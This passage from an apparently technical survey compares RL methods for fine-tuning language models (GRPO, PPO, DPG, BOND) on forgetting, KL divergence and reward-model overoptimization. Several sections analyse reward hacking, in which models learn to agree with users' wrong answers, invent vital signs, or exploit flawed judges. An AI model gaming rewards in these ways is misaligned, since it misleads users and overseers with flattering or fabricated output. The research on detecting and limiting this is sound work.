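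In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) as training tasks, and tested each model on the ones it had not trained on, plus MATH and two safety benchmarks. They ran GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers, and Self-SFT, which trains on the initial model's own correct answers.

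On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. The next table covers the two smaller models. "Drop" is the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, and "KL" is KL(a‖π) on the trained task.

| Model and method | IFEval: drop | IFEval: KL | MMLU: drop | MMLU: KL | Countdown: drop | Countdown: KL |
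|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 797 |
| Llama 1B, supervised | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,255 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 71 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896 |
| Qwen 1.5B, supervised | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 847 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 35 |

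These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little in most cases, though they learned much less on Countdown than those trained with GRPO.

Some of the measured forgetting may reflect a change in how the model responds rather than lost knowledge. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended chat fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, which could happen if the model treated every message as a number puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representations had changed, using random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical structure.

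How much RL damages a model depends heavily on how easily bad text can earn the reward, so these results need not contradict the GPT-2 experiments, where RL without a penalty destroyed the model's language. A text that repeats a required word earns full reward however bad it is, and a string of digits can satisfy the translation rule, but nonsense rarely contains the right answer to a chemistry question.

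### Does drift predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the KL divergence KL(a‖π), measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. Across their language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A closer test of the idea used a small image classifier. It was first trained to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. KL(a‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, KL(π‖a) explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights or internal activations explained more than 58%.

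Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation. When Qwen 1.5B was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a third of the KL of ordinary supervised fine-tuning but slightly more forgetting. A linear fit can understate the relation here, because KL ranges from 0.4 to 1,255 nats while accuracy can fall only by a limited amount. Even so, low KL is at best a rough indicator of how much a model has retained.

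The image task also comes closest to testing distribution matching directly. In one supervised run, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In another, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle, labels came from the distribution closest to the base model among those that are always correct. That distribution is the filtered target. Supervised training on exact samples from it minimizes the same forward KL as DPG, and it caused less forgetting than GRPO.

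The test favored the filtered target because the base model had already learned to spread its probability evenly over the labels with the correct parity. Matching the target therefore required little change, whereas always choosing one of five equally likely labels gives a KL divergence from the base model of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Exact samples were also easy to draw because there were only ten possible labels. A language model has far more possible outputs, and the correct ones may be rare.

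Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a yes-or-no reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the base model. The proof treats RL as repeatedly filtering the current policy's outputs and fitting the policy to those that remain. It assumes that the fit becomes nearly exact and that the policies belong to a family that generally excludes neural networks. Actual RL takes small gradient steps, which can favor common correct answers over rare ones. The oracle's lead over GRPO also suggests that RL doesn't reach the closest solution in practice.

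### Two meanings of "forward KL"

The 2022 papers presented forward-KL matching as a way to avoid forgetting. In 2025 experiments, supervised fine-tuning, which also minimizes a forward KL, caused far more forgetting than RL. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the divergence, since KL-penalized RL minimizes a reverse KL.

Their derivation uses the same symbol for the "optimal policy" in supervised fine-tuning and penalized RL, but the two distributions are different. In supervised fine-tuning, the optimal policy is the source of the training answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In penalized RL, it is the tilted target, which comes from the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same explanation in terms of direction, but notes that the target is the training data for supervised fine-tuning and the reward-optimal policy for RL.

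A calculation by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, helps separate the target from the direction. Suppose old and new behavior never overlap, and the policy can already produce both perfectly. Let m be the target's share of old behavior and w the policy's share. Then

KL(p‖π) = m·ln(m/w) + (1−m)·ln((1−m)/(1−w)).

The reverse KL is the same formula with m and w exchanged. Both divergences are zero only at w = m, so minimizing either one preserves the old behavior if the target contains it. When the data contain only new behavior, m is 0 and the forward KL becomes −ln(1−w), which is lowest at w = 0, where the old behavior has disappeared completely. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this, and the policy then keeps the old behavior in the same proportion as the mixture.

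Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan credit the reverse KL with preventing this collapse, but the difference they prove is due to the target. In their analysis, the reverse-KL target includes the old behavior and the supervised target does not. If the reverse-KL target contained only the new behavior, the reverse KL would be infinite for any w above zero, so minimizing it would eliminate the old behavior too.

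Chen and colleagues' simulation has a similar ambiguity. They fitted a policy curve with either one or two peaks to a target with an old peak and a new one. With one peak, forward KL lost slightly less of its overlap with the old peak than reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70). With two peaks, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL almost nothing. But the paper describes the forward-KL samples as coming from the new peak alone. The two-peak forward-KL run also used 15 times the learning rate, because it failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate.

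Two studies give more direct evidence that the direction of the KL divergence is not the main cause of forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers generated during GRPO training. The loss was again a forward KL, but the model forgot only slightly more than under GRPO. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

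### Why Self-SFT still forgets

The target can't be the whole explanation, because Self-SFT caused a great deal of forgetting on unrelated abilities. Self-SFT is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a form of distribution matching that trains toward the filtered target.

Judging by the KL figures, these models seem to have ended up far from the filtered target. If the base model is right 1% of the time, and a policy raises this to 99% without changing the relative probabilities among right answers or among wrong ones, KL(a‖π) is about 4.5 nats. Self-SFT reached 25 and 52 nats on IFEval and more than 790 on Countdown, far more drift than better accuracy requires.

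One plausible reason is memorization. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept the correct ones, so the training set contained at most five texts per prompt, while the filtered target contains a vast number. The loss is lowest when the policy produces only those texts, even though each may have been extremely unlikely under the base model. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the new task stayed below what the higher rate achieved, even with more passes over the data.

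Fresh samples reduced forgetting much more. Chen and colleagues tried Iterative-SFT, which generates a new set of correct answers from the current model at the start of each pass. On IFEval and MMLU with two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on outside data, with little or no forgetting. Part of the benefit may come from the changing target, since each new set contains the current model's correct answers rather than the base model's.

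DPG normally takes its target from the base model and its samples from the policy or a recent copy of it. Both features were associated with less forgetting in these experiments. Unlike Iterative-SFT, DPG reweights its samples so that the target stays fixed. With a baseline, the weights also shrink to zero as the policy reaches the target, which reduces the pressure to memorize any one text. It is therefore reasonable to expect DPG to forget less than Self-SFT, but the large weights that make its gradient noisy could still cause unnecessary drift.

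### Rehearsing solved problems

*The Choice of Divergence* keeps RL for problems the base model finds difficult and adds a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon term for those it has mastered. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write SQL database queries. A training question counted as mastered if the base model answered it correctly in at least six of eight attempts. The forward-KL term trains the policy on stored correct answers to these questions, so the method in effect combines RL on hard questions with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on easy ones.

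The table gives results on BIRD, the SQL collection used for training; Spider, another SQL collection; and six mathematics benchmarks. Greedy accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when the model chooses the most probable token at each step. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and looser clipping.

| Method | BIRD: greedy | Spider: greedy | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics: average pass@k |
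|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL term | 60.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon term | 62.8 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The mathematics scores allow between 8 and 64 attempts per problem, so they measure coverage, and GRPO's loss of eight points on them need not contradict the finding that RL forgets little. On Spider, GRPO raised greedy accuracy by two points while pass@16 fell by almost 13. RL can apparently preserve a model's usual answer on related tasks while removing much of the variety in its answers. The 2025 comparisons with supervised fine-tuning mostly measured accuracy, so they could have missed such a loss.

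The gains from the forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon terms are large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the divergence. The reverse-KL penalty applied to all training questions, and RL continued on all of them, whereas the other two terms applied only to correct answers to mastered questions, which were removed from RL. Removing those questions and adding the term both seem to matter. With the Jensen-Shannon term almost switched off, pass@16 on Spider was 80.8, compared with 76.7 for DAPO and 84.1 with the term at full strength. A reverse-KL penalty on mastered questions alone would have been the natural control.

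The mathematics score was preserved even though the rehearsal also used only SQL questions, so the objective did not directly protect mathematics. This result is encouraging for methods that stay close to the base model's correct answers, but Self-SFT also trained on such answers and forgot a lot. The small weight on the forward-KL term (0.01), or the RL alongside it, may explain the difference.

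### Untested: DPG on unrelated abilities

The main DPG comparisons, from GPT-2 in 2020 to Lean in 2025, report results on the trained task or closely related ones. Kruszewski and colleagues list their focus on Lean as a limitation. Whether DPG preserves unrelated abilities better than RL therefore appears to be untested. The evidence for the 2022 claim about catastrophic forgetting covers only drift and text quality, and comes mainly from comparisons with REINFORCE.

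DPG would also face a stronger baseline now than in 2022. GRPO lost less than one point on other tasks in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, so DPG has little room to improve on its average accuracy. There is more room to improve coverage on other tasks, because GRPO lost coverage after SQL training. A useful test would be to train DPG, GRPO and Self-SFT from the same base model to the same accuracy on one task, then measure pass@1 and pass@k on unrelated benchmarks.

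## Does a fixed target inherit the flaws of the reward model?

In most of the DPG experiments, the reward was close to what the experimenters wanted, such as a required word or a valid Lean proof. A reward model trained on human comparisons is much less reliable, because it gives high scores to some outputs that people would judge bad, which are called reward-model exploits.

Korbak and colleagues' paper on the Bayesian view of KL-penalized RL separates two ways in which fine-tuning can fail. The target distribution can fail to reflect what people want, or training can fail to approximate the target. Distribution matching addresses only the second failure. A target built from a flawed reward assigns probability to outputs that exploit the flaws, and simple formulas give the share of the target's probability that these outputs receive.

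### The odds of an exploit

The odds formula for the tilted target applies directly to exploits. If an exploit scores Δ higher than ordinary text, then

odds of the exploit in the target = odds in the base model × exp(Δ/β).

The table gives the exploit's share of the target for a gap of Δ = 1.

| Exploit's base probability | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
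| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 33% |

Halving β squares the multiplier, from about 22,000 at β = 0.1 to 485 million at β = 0.05. An exploit that the base model writes once in a million texts makes up about 2% of the target at β = 0.1, but more than half once β falls below 0.072. The same formula applies to a family of exploits with similar scores, so a thousand variants that each appear once in a billion texts together take up as much of the target as a single exploit that appears once in a million.

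Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, acted as the judge. Each question allowed only the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted target exactly, without training. At β = 0.25 (4 in the paper, which uses β for the inverse), tilting raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. The odds of a wrong answer rose about 19-fold, roughly what a uniform reward gap of 0.73 would produce.

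Checking the judge on typical outputs does little to reveal such errors. Suppose one in a million of the base model's texts is an exploit, which the judge scores at 1 when its true value is −1, and the judge scores everything else correctly. The judge's mean squared error on the base model's texts is then only four millionths, but at β = 0.05 nearly every text sampled from the target distribution is an exploit.

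### False acceptances in a filtered target

A filter has no score gap to exploit, but it can accept wrong answers. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and 0.5% of its outputs are wrong answers that the checker accepts. The acceptance rate Z is then 5.5%, and the false share of the target is

0.5 / (5 + 0.5) = 9%.

A policy that matches this target perfectly passes the check every time and is wrong 9% of the time, whichever divergence the training minimized. The error rate is higher on harder questions, where extra training is supposed to help most. If the base model is correct 0.1% of the time and the checker still wrongly accepts 0.5% of its outputs, the target puts 83% of its probability on wrong answers.

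Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe the general problem that conditioning a model on an observation selects everything that could have produced it. If a camera shows a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens. The filtered target similarly conditions on the checker's acceptance, and the base model's probabilities determine how often an accepted answer is right.

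A filter keeps the base model's proportions, so the odds of a right answer in the first example stay at ten to one. A reward model that scored the wrong answers slightly higher could reverse those odds at a small β. A filtered target is therefore safer when a good checker exists. Using a reward model as the filter, by accepting every text that scores above a high threshold, is less safe because exploits are likely to be overrepresented among the highest-scoring texts.

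### The limit on amplification

A fixed target does put a known limit on the reward model's influence. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the tilt can multiply the odds of any group of texts by at most exp(R/β). With R = 1, that is about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A filtered target multiplies the probability of every accepted text by 1/Z, or about 18 in the first example above.

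Someone who knows that a particular failure occurs in fewer than one in a billion base-model texts could use the limit to choose a safe β, but nobody has such a figure for most failures because establishing it would take billions of samples. The limit is also too loose to be useful at the small values of β common in practice.

KL-penalized RL with the same reward and β has the same optimum, so it has the same limit there. A weaker guarantee holds even before it reaches the optimum. Any policy that scores at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective must satisfy

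KL(π‖a) ≤ R/β,

because its reward can't have risen by more than R. Plain RL with β = 0 has no such bound. Neither does a controller that keeps lowering β to reach a chosen KL, as in the GPT-2 experiments with PPO.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit requires a bounded reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what can happen when the reward is unbounded. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often extreme errors occur in the base model's texts. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

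Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL from the base model that is arbitrarily small. When the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the base model in the limit. The policy in the proof makes texts that score above a very high threshold slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL of only 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, e^−t, the same increase in the average requires a KL of at least 7.6 nats.

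When r is heavy-tailed, a fixed target offers no protection, because the tilted target does not exist. Its normalizer, the base model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. Real models write texts of limited length, so the sum is finite, but a few extremely overrated texts could still account for most of it. Filtering by score does no better. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including independence between error and quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average quality of the accepted texts falls back to the base model's average as the acceptance threshold rises.

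True quality under the tilted target grows without bound as β approaches zero if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This result requires independence. If the errors are large only for texts of near-average quality, strict selection on the proxy mostly picks those texts, and true quality stops improving.

Existing reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts, and searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for adversarial attacks. Writing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search wasn't exhaustive, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Clipping the reward removes any heavy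 tail, but the exploits in the table above remain because their reward gap is only 1.

### True reward as optimization increases

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on flawed rewards. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured its reward under both the proxy and the gold model.

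The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π‖a), the gold reward under PPO followed

gold reward = d·(A − B·ln d),

which peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1). For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was d·(A − B·d). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of B, so the gold reward declined less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL.

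Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, but one set compared several penalty strengths. At a given KL, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The tilted target has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so the penalty moved the policy closer to that optimum, but all of the additional proxy reward was error. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on hyperparameters.

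Their comparison of PPO with best-of-n supports the same conclusion. Best-of-n gains far more proxy reward per nat of KL, so in that respect it is much closer to the tilted target. But when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. A method can therefore come closer to the optimal trade-off between proxy reward and KL and still reach a lower true reward.

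A KL penalty can still be very useful to someone who can't measure the true reward and doesn't know when to stop training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO on an ordinary proxy performed much better with KL regularization than without it, and that the unregularized policy ended up with a high KL. This is consistent with the result of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL. When the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, PPO did better without the regularization.

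*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Han and colleagues showed that DPO minimizes the forward KL to the tilted target, so this is some evidence that the forward KL doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, though DPG might behave differently.

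### Sampling from the tilted target without training

A decline after fine-tuning can come from the training method as well as the target, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Several recent experiments avoid this problem by drawing many responses from the base model and selecting or reweighting them to approximate the tilted target without fine-tuning the model.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use best-of-n with n drawn from a Poisson distribution. If each response's reward is its percentile rank, the resulting KL is within 0.007 nats of the tilted target's at equal reward. They applied this method to a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and small proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences. In some runs, the true reward again rose and then fell. No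 policy had been trained, so the decline came from the target.

As 1/β increases, the average true reward under the tilted target changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under that target, which explains the turning point. A proxy that correlates well with quality in the base model's texts guarantees only that the first small tilt helps. Once the target has moved into a region where higher proxy scores go with worse texts, a stronger tilt lowers the true reward. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy perfect except among the top 5% of its scores, where they reversed its relation to the true reward. Choosing the right tilt strength then gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

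Finding the right tilt strength requires some true labels. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) show how much it depends on the quality of the proxy. They used multiple-choice science questions, which allow exact sampling, and a synthetic proxy that picked the right answer at a chosen rate. The base model was 63.4% accurate. With 200 labeled questions for calibration, the best tilt was strong for an accurate proxy but zero for one that was 40% accurate, roughly the level of guessing, so no single β would have been right for both.

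More preference data makes a stronger tilt safe, but the safe strength grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They reweighted 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts according to the tilted target. The true reward at the best β grew approximately with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory gives a matching upper bound and implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

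These experiments probably understate the danger at small β. A pool of 8,192 responses has less than a 1% chance of containing an exploit with a base probability of one in a million. At β = 0.05, such an exploit could hold nearly all of the true target's probability, but the reweighted pool would usually not contain it.

### How training changes the share of exploits

A trained policy can produce exploits more or less often than its target. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million exploit has a target share of 2.2%. If a policy still writes it at the base rate and otherwise matches the target, its forward KL is 0.19 nats and its reverse KL is only 0.02. Forward KL thus puts much more pressure on the policy to include the exploit in its proper proportion. At β = 0.05, however, reverse KL also heavily penalizes leaving the exploit out. It is 6.2 nats for a policy that never writes the exploit and 0.002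 nats for one that writes nothing else.

A run that never samples the exploit can't learn it under either divergence. With 100,000 samples, about the number in the Lean experiments, a policy that stays at the base rate has a 90% chance of never producing it. Such a run avoids the exploit only by chance, and the odds may worsen as training changes the policy. If training favors flattery in general, for instance, an extreme form of flattery that the base model almost never wrote also becomes more likely.

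The first such sample would cause a very large update in DPG, because at β = 0.1 the exploit's weight p(x)/π(x) is about 21,500, while ordinary texts have weights near 1. A cap on the weights, like the cap of 10 in α-DPG, would slow the shift toward the exploit. Caps that make training more stable may therefore also provide some protection against rare exploits, but they may make training miss rare good answers in the same way.

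With a faulty checker, a fixed target can be much safer than plain RL. In the earlier example, the base model answers the question correctly 5% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 0.5% of the time. If the correct answers are spread evenly over 100 different texts and the false answer is a single text, the false answer is ten times as likely as any one correct answer. Plain RL favors the accepted text that is already most likely, so a policy with a separate score for each text would end up writing almost only the false answer. The filtered target keeps the false answer's share at 9%. In a real network, the outcome of plain RL would be less extreme because similar correct answers reinforce one another, but a short, repeatable trick still has an advantage over varied correct solutions.

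### Correcting the reward

The errors are in the reward, so more accurate matching can't remove them, but new labels can if they cover the right texts. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with the truth wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on answers sampled from the base model, the error under the tilted target was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct. They then sampled from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives extra weight to any answer that could become common after optimizing some reward close to the judge's. With 256 labels on answers sampled this way, the error fell to 2.1%, below the base model's 3.1%.

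A second experiment used DPO and a judge that scored completeness to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from transcripts. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%.

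A target that stays fixed throughout training can't incorporate labels collected along the way. Developers often retrain the reward model on the latest policy's outputs, which replaces the target each time. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by B·d·ln k, assuming the coefficients A and B stay the same in every round. Distribution matching can also build a new target after each round, but the limit on amplification then applies to each round separately, and the amplification factors multiply across rounds.

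### The missing test of DPG against PPO

No published experiment appears to compare DPG with PPO using a true reward separate from the training reward. In the GPT-2 and Lean comparisons, the same classifier, word list or proof checker defined both the target and the measure of success. The conditional DPG experiments come closest because they used human translations and summaries as an independent measure, but the PPO baseline hardly learned those tasks.

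A proper test could begin with the gold and proxy models of Gao and colleagues, with the proxy's scores clipped to a known range. It should also include planted exploits, which the experimenters could create by adding a fixed bonus to the proxy score of any response that contains one of several useless phrases and subtracting the same amount from its gold score. If the phrases ranged in base frequency from one in a hundred to one in a million, the odds formula would predict how common each would be in the target.

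DPG and PPO would train toward the same tilted target at several fixed values of β. A third method, f-DPG with reverse KL, would show whether any difference comes from the direction of the divergence or from PPO's clipping and critic. For a fair comparison, all three would need the same number of samples, similar tuning effort and several seeds.

Experiments should also measure the gold reward of the target distribution itself. One can draw exact samples from the target by generating texts from the base model and accepting each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. At β = 0.25 and a reward range of 1, this takes at most 55 attempts per accepted text on average. Comparing the gold reward of these samples with that of the trained model's samples would separate the harm done by the target from the harm, or accidental benefit, of failing to match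 it.

The measurements could follow *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which compared DPO with PPO on a sentiment task with a known true reward. It ran PPO with four target KL values from 3 to 12 nats and evaluated each policy every 100 training steps. DPO achieved higher true reward at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward, so two methods with the same objective can differ a great deal. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing different optimizers by KL alone, so the results should also be plotted against proxy reward.

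Average rewards can hide rare but serious failures, so they would not be enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticizes the usual method for this reason and compares whole distributions of rewards, since errors among the highest scores affect training most. One could also count how often each policy writes the planted phrases. If DPG earned more gold reward than PPO but wrote the phrases less often than its target does, its advantage would come partly from failing to match the target.

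## Why production training rarely uses distribution matching

Developers who publish their training methods mostly report using PPO, GRPO or a close variant, even though DPG has been public since 2019 and adding it to an RL training loop takes little more than a new formula for weighting each sample.

### What developers report using

PPO came first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a reward model's score and a KL penalty toward a reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO too, and many early efforts elsewhere built on that. GRPO later became popular for reasoning tasks. Newer variants such as GSPO and CISPO change how training corrects for slightly outdated samples, but they still maximize reward.

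DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, describes its methods in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using GRPO with a KL penalty whose strength varies by domain, and adds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain for its next model, again using GRPO with similar settings. DeepSeek mentions neither DPG nor f-DPG in its accounts of post-training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using a variation of GRPO, with rewards from programs that check the answers. However, most of the available detail comes from a small sample of two developers, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma team.

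Closed laboratories disclose less. OpenAI's system card for o1 describes large-scale RL, a phrase that doesn't identify the algorithm, the KL coefficient or the reference model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish these details for their strongest models. Models with released weights can lack them too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with a thinking mode added, and names no RL algorithm. Some laboratory may therefore be using DPG without having disclosed it.

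### BOND: training toward the best of N samples

Google's Gemma models are the clearest exception to the pattern. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) introduced BOND, a method they call distribution matching, and Google used it to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 3's RL phase used improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average model weights (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Gemma 4's post-training is similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests but does not confirm that Google still uses BOND.

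BOND stands for best-of-N distillation. Best-of-N sampling makes every answer N times as expensive, so BOND trains a policy to produce such answers in one attempt. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's texts that score no higher than x. When no single text is very likely, the target is approximately

p_N(x) = N·a(x)·F(x)^(N−1).

Best-of-N sampling returns a text x when any one of the N samples is x and the other N−1 score no higher. At N = 16, the target distribution multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring text by 16 and the probability of a text at the 90th percentile by 3.3. It divides the probability of a median text by about 2,000.

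This is a tilted target with reward ln F(x) and β = 1/(N−1). Only the ranking of texts matters, so once an exploit ranks first, a higher score doesn't make it more likely. No text can become more than N times as likely as under the base model. At N = 16, an exploit that the base model writes once in a million texts has a probability of at most one in 62,500 under the target. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using the ranking makes this reward harder to exploit than an ordinary one.

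The loss mixes both directions of the KL divergence:

(1−w)·KL(p_N‖π) + w·KL(π‖p_N).

The forward part amounts to supervised training on the winners of best-of-N sampling, and the reverse part is a policy gradient with a KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues tested three values of w on news summaries with a T5 model and N = 8. An equal mix reduced both divergences and raised the reward ranking of the policy's texts about as much as reverse KL alone. Forward KL alone raised it less.

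A large N is expensive during training, so the practical version, J-BOND, works in small steps. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as taking the best of four original samples, and ten such rounds give the best of 1,024. J-BOND therefore trains toward the best-of-2 distribution of an anchor, which is a slowly moving average of past policies. For each prompt, it draws two samples from the anchor and one from the policy, then does the following:

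1. It trains the policy to imitate the better of the two anchor samples. This is the forward part.
2. It gives the policy's sample a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor samples and 0 otherwise, then applies a penalized policy gradient. This is the reverse part.
3. It moves the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the policy's, 2% in the main experiment.

The value −ln 16 makes the reward correct on average for a text of median quality. Such a text loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = −ln 2, which equals ln F(x) at F = 0.5.

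J-BOND has no fixed target because its anchor moves. The limit on how much it can amplify an output's probability also doubles with each full round, so after 20 rounds an exploit could become about a million times as likely as under the base model.

### BOND against KL-penalized REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with KL-penalized REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. They ran REINFORCE at four penalty strengths (β from 0.001 to 1), with two samples per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline. J-BOND achieved more reward than any of these runs at the same KL from the starting model. It also kept improving steadily without anyone having to choose a final penalty strength.

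Testing several values of β makes this a better comparison than the GPT-2 experiments that used a single KL goal for PPO. At any given KL, no distribution has a higher average reward than the tilted target of KL-penalized RL. J-BOND's lead therefore can't come from a better target, and the REINFORCE runs must have ended short of their optimum.

The moving anchor may explain much of the difference. When Sessa and colleagues replaced it with an anchor updated every 50 steps, the reward stayed the same but KL rose significantly. The REINFORCE runs had no comparable averaging, so a REINFORCE run with a moving anchor would have been a useful control. The comparison also measured success with the reward model used in training, so it doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

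### Matching in other recipes

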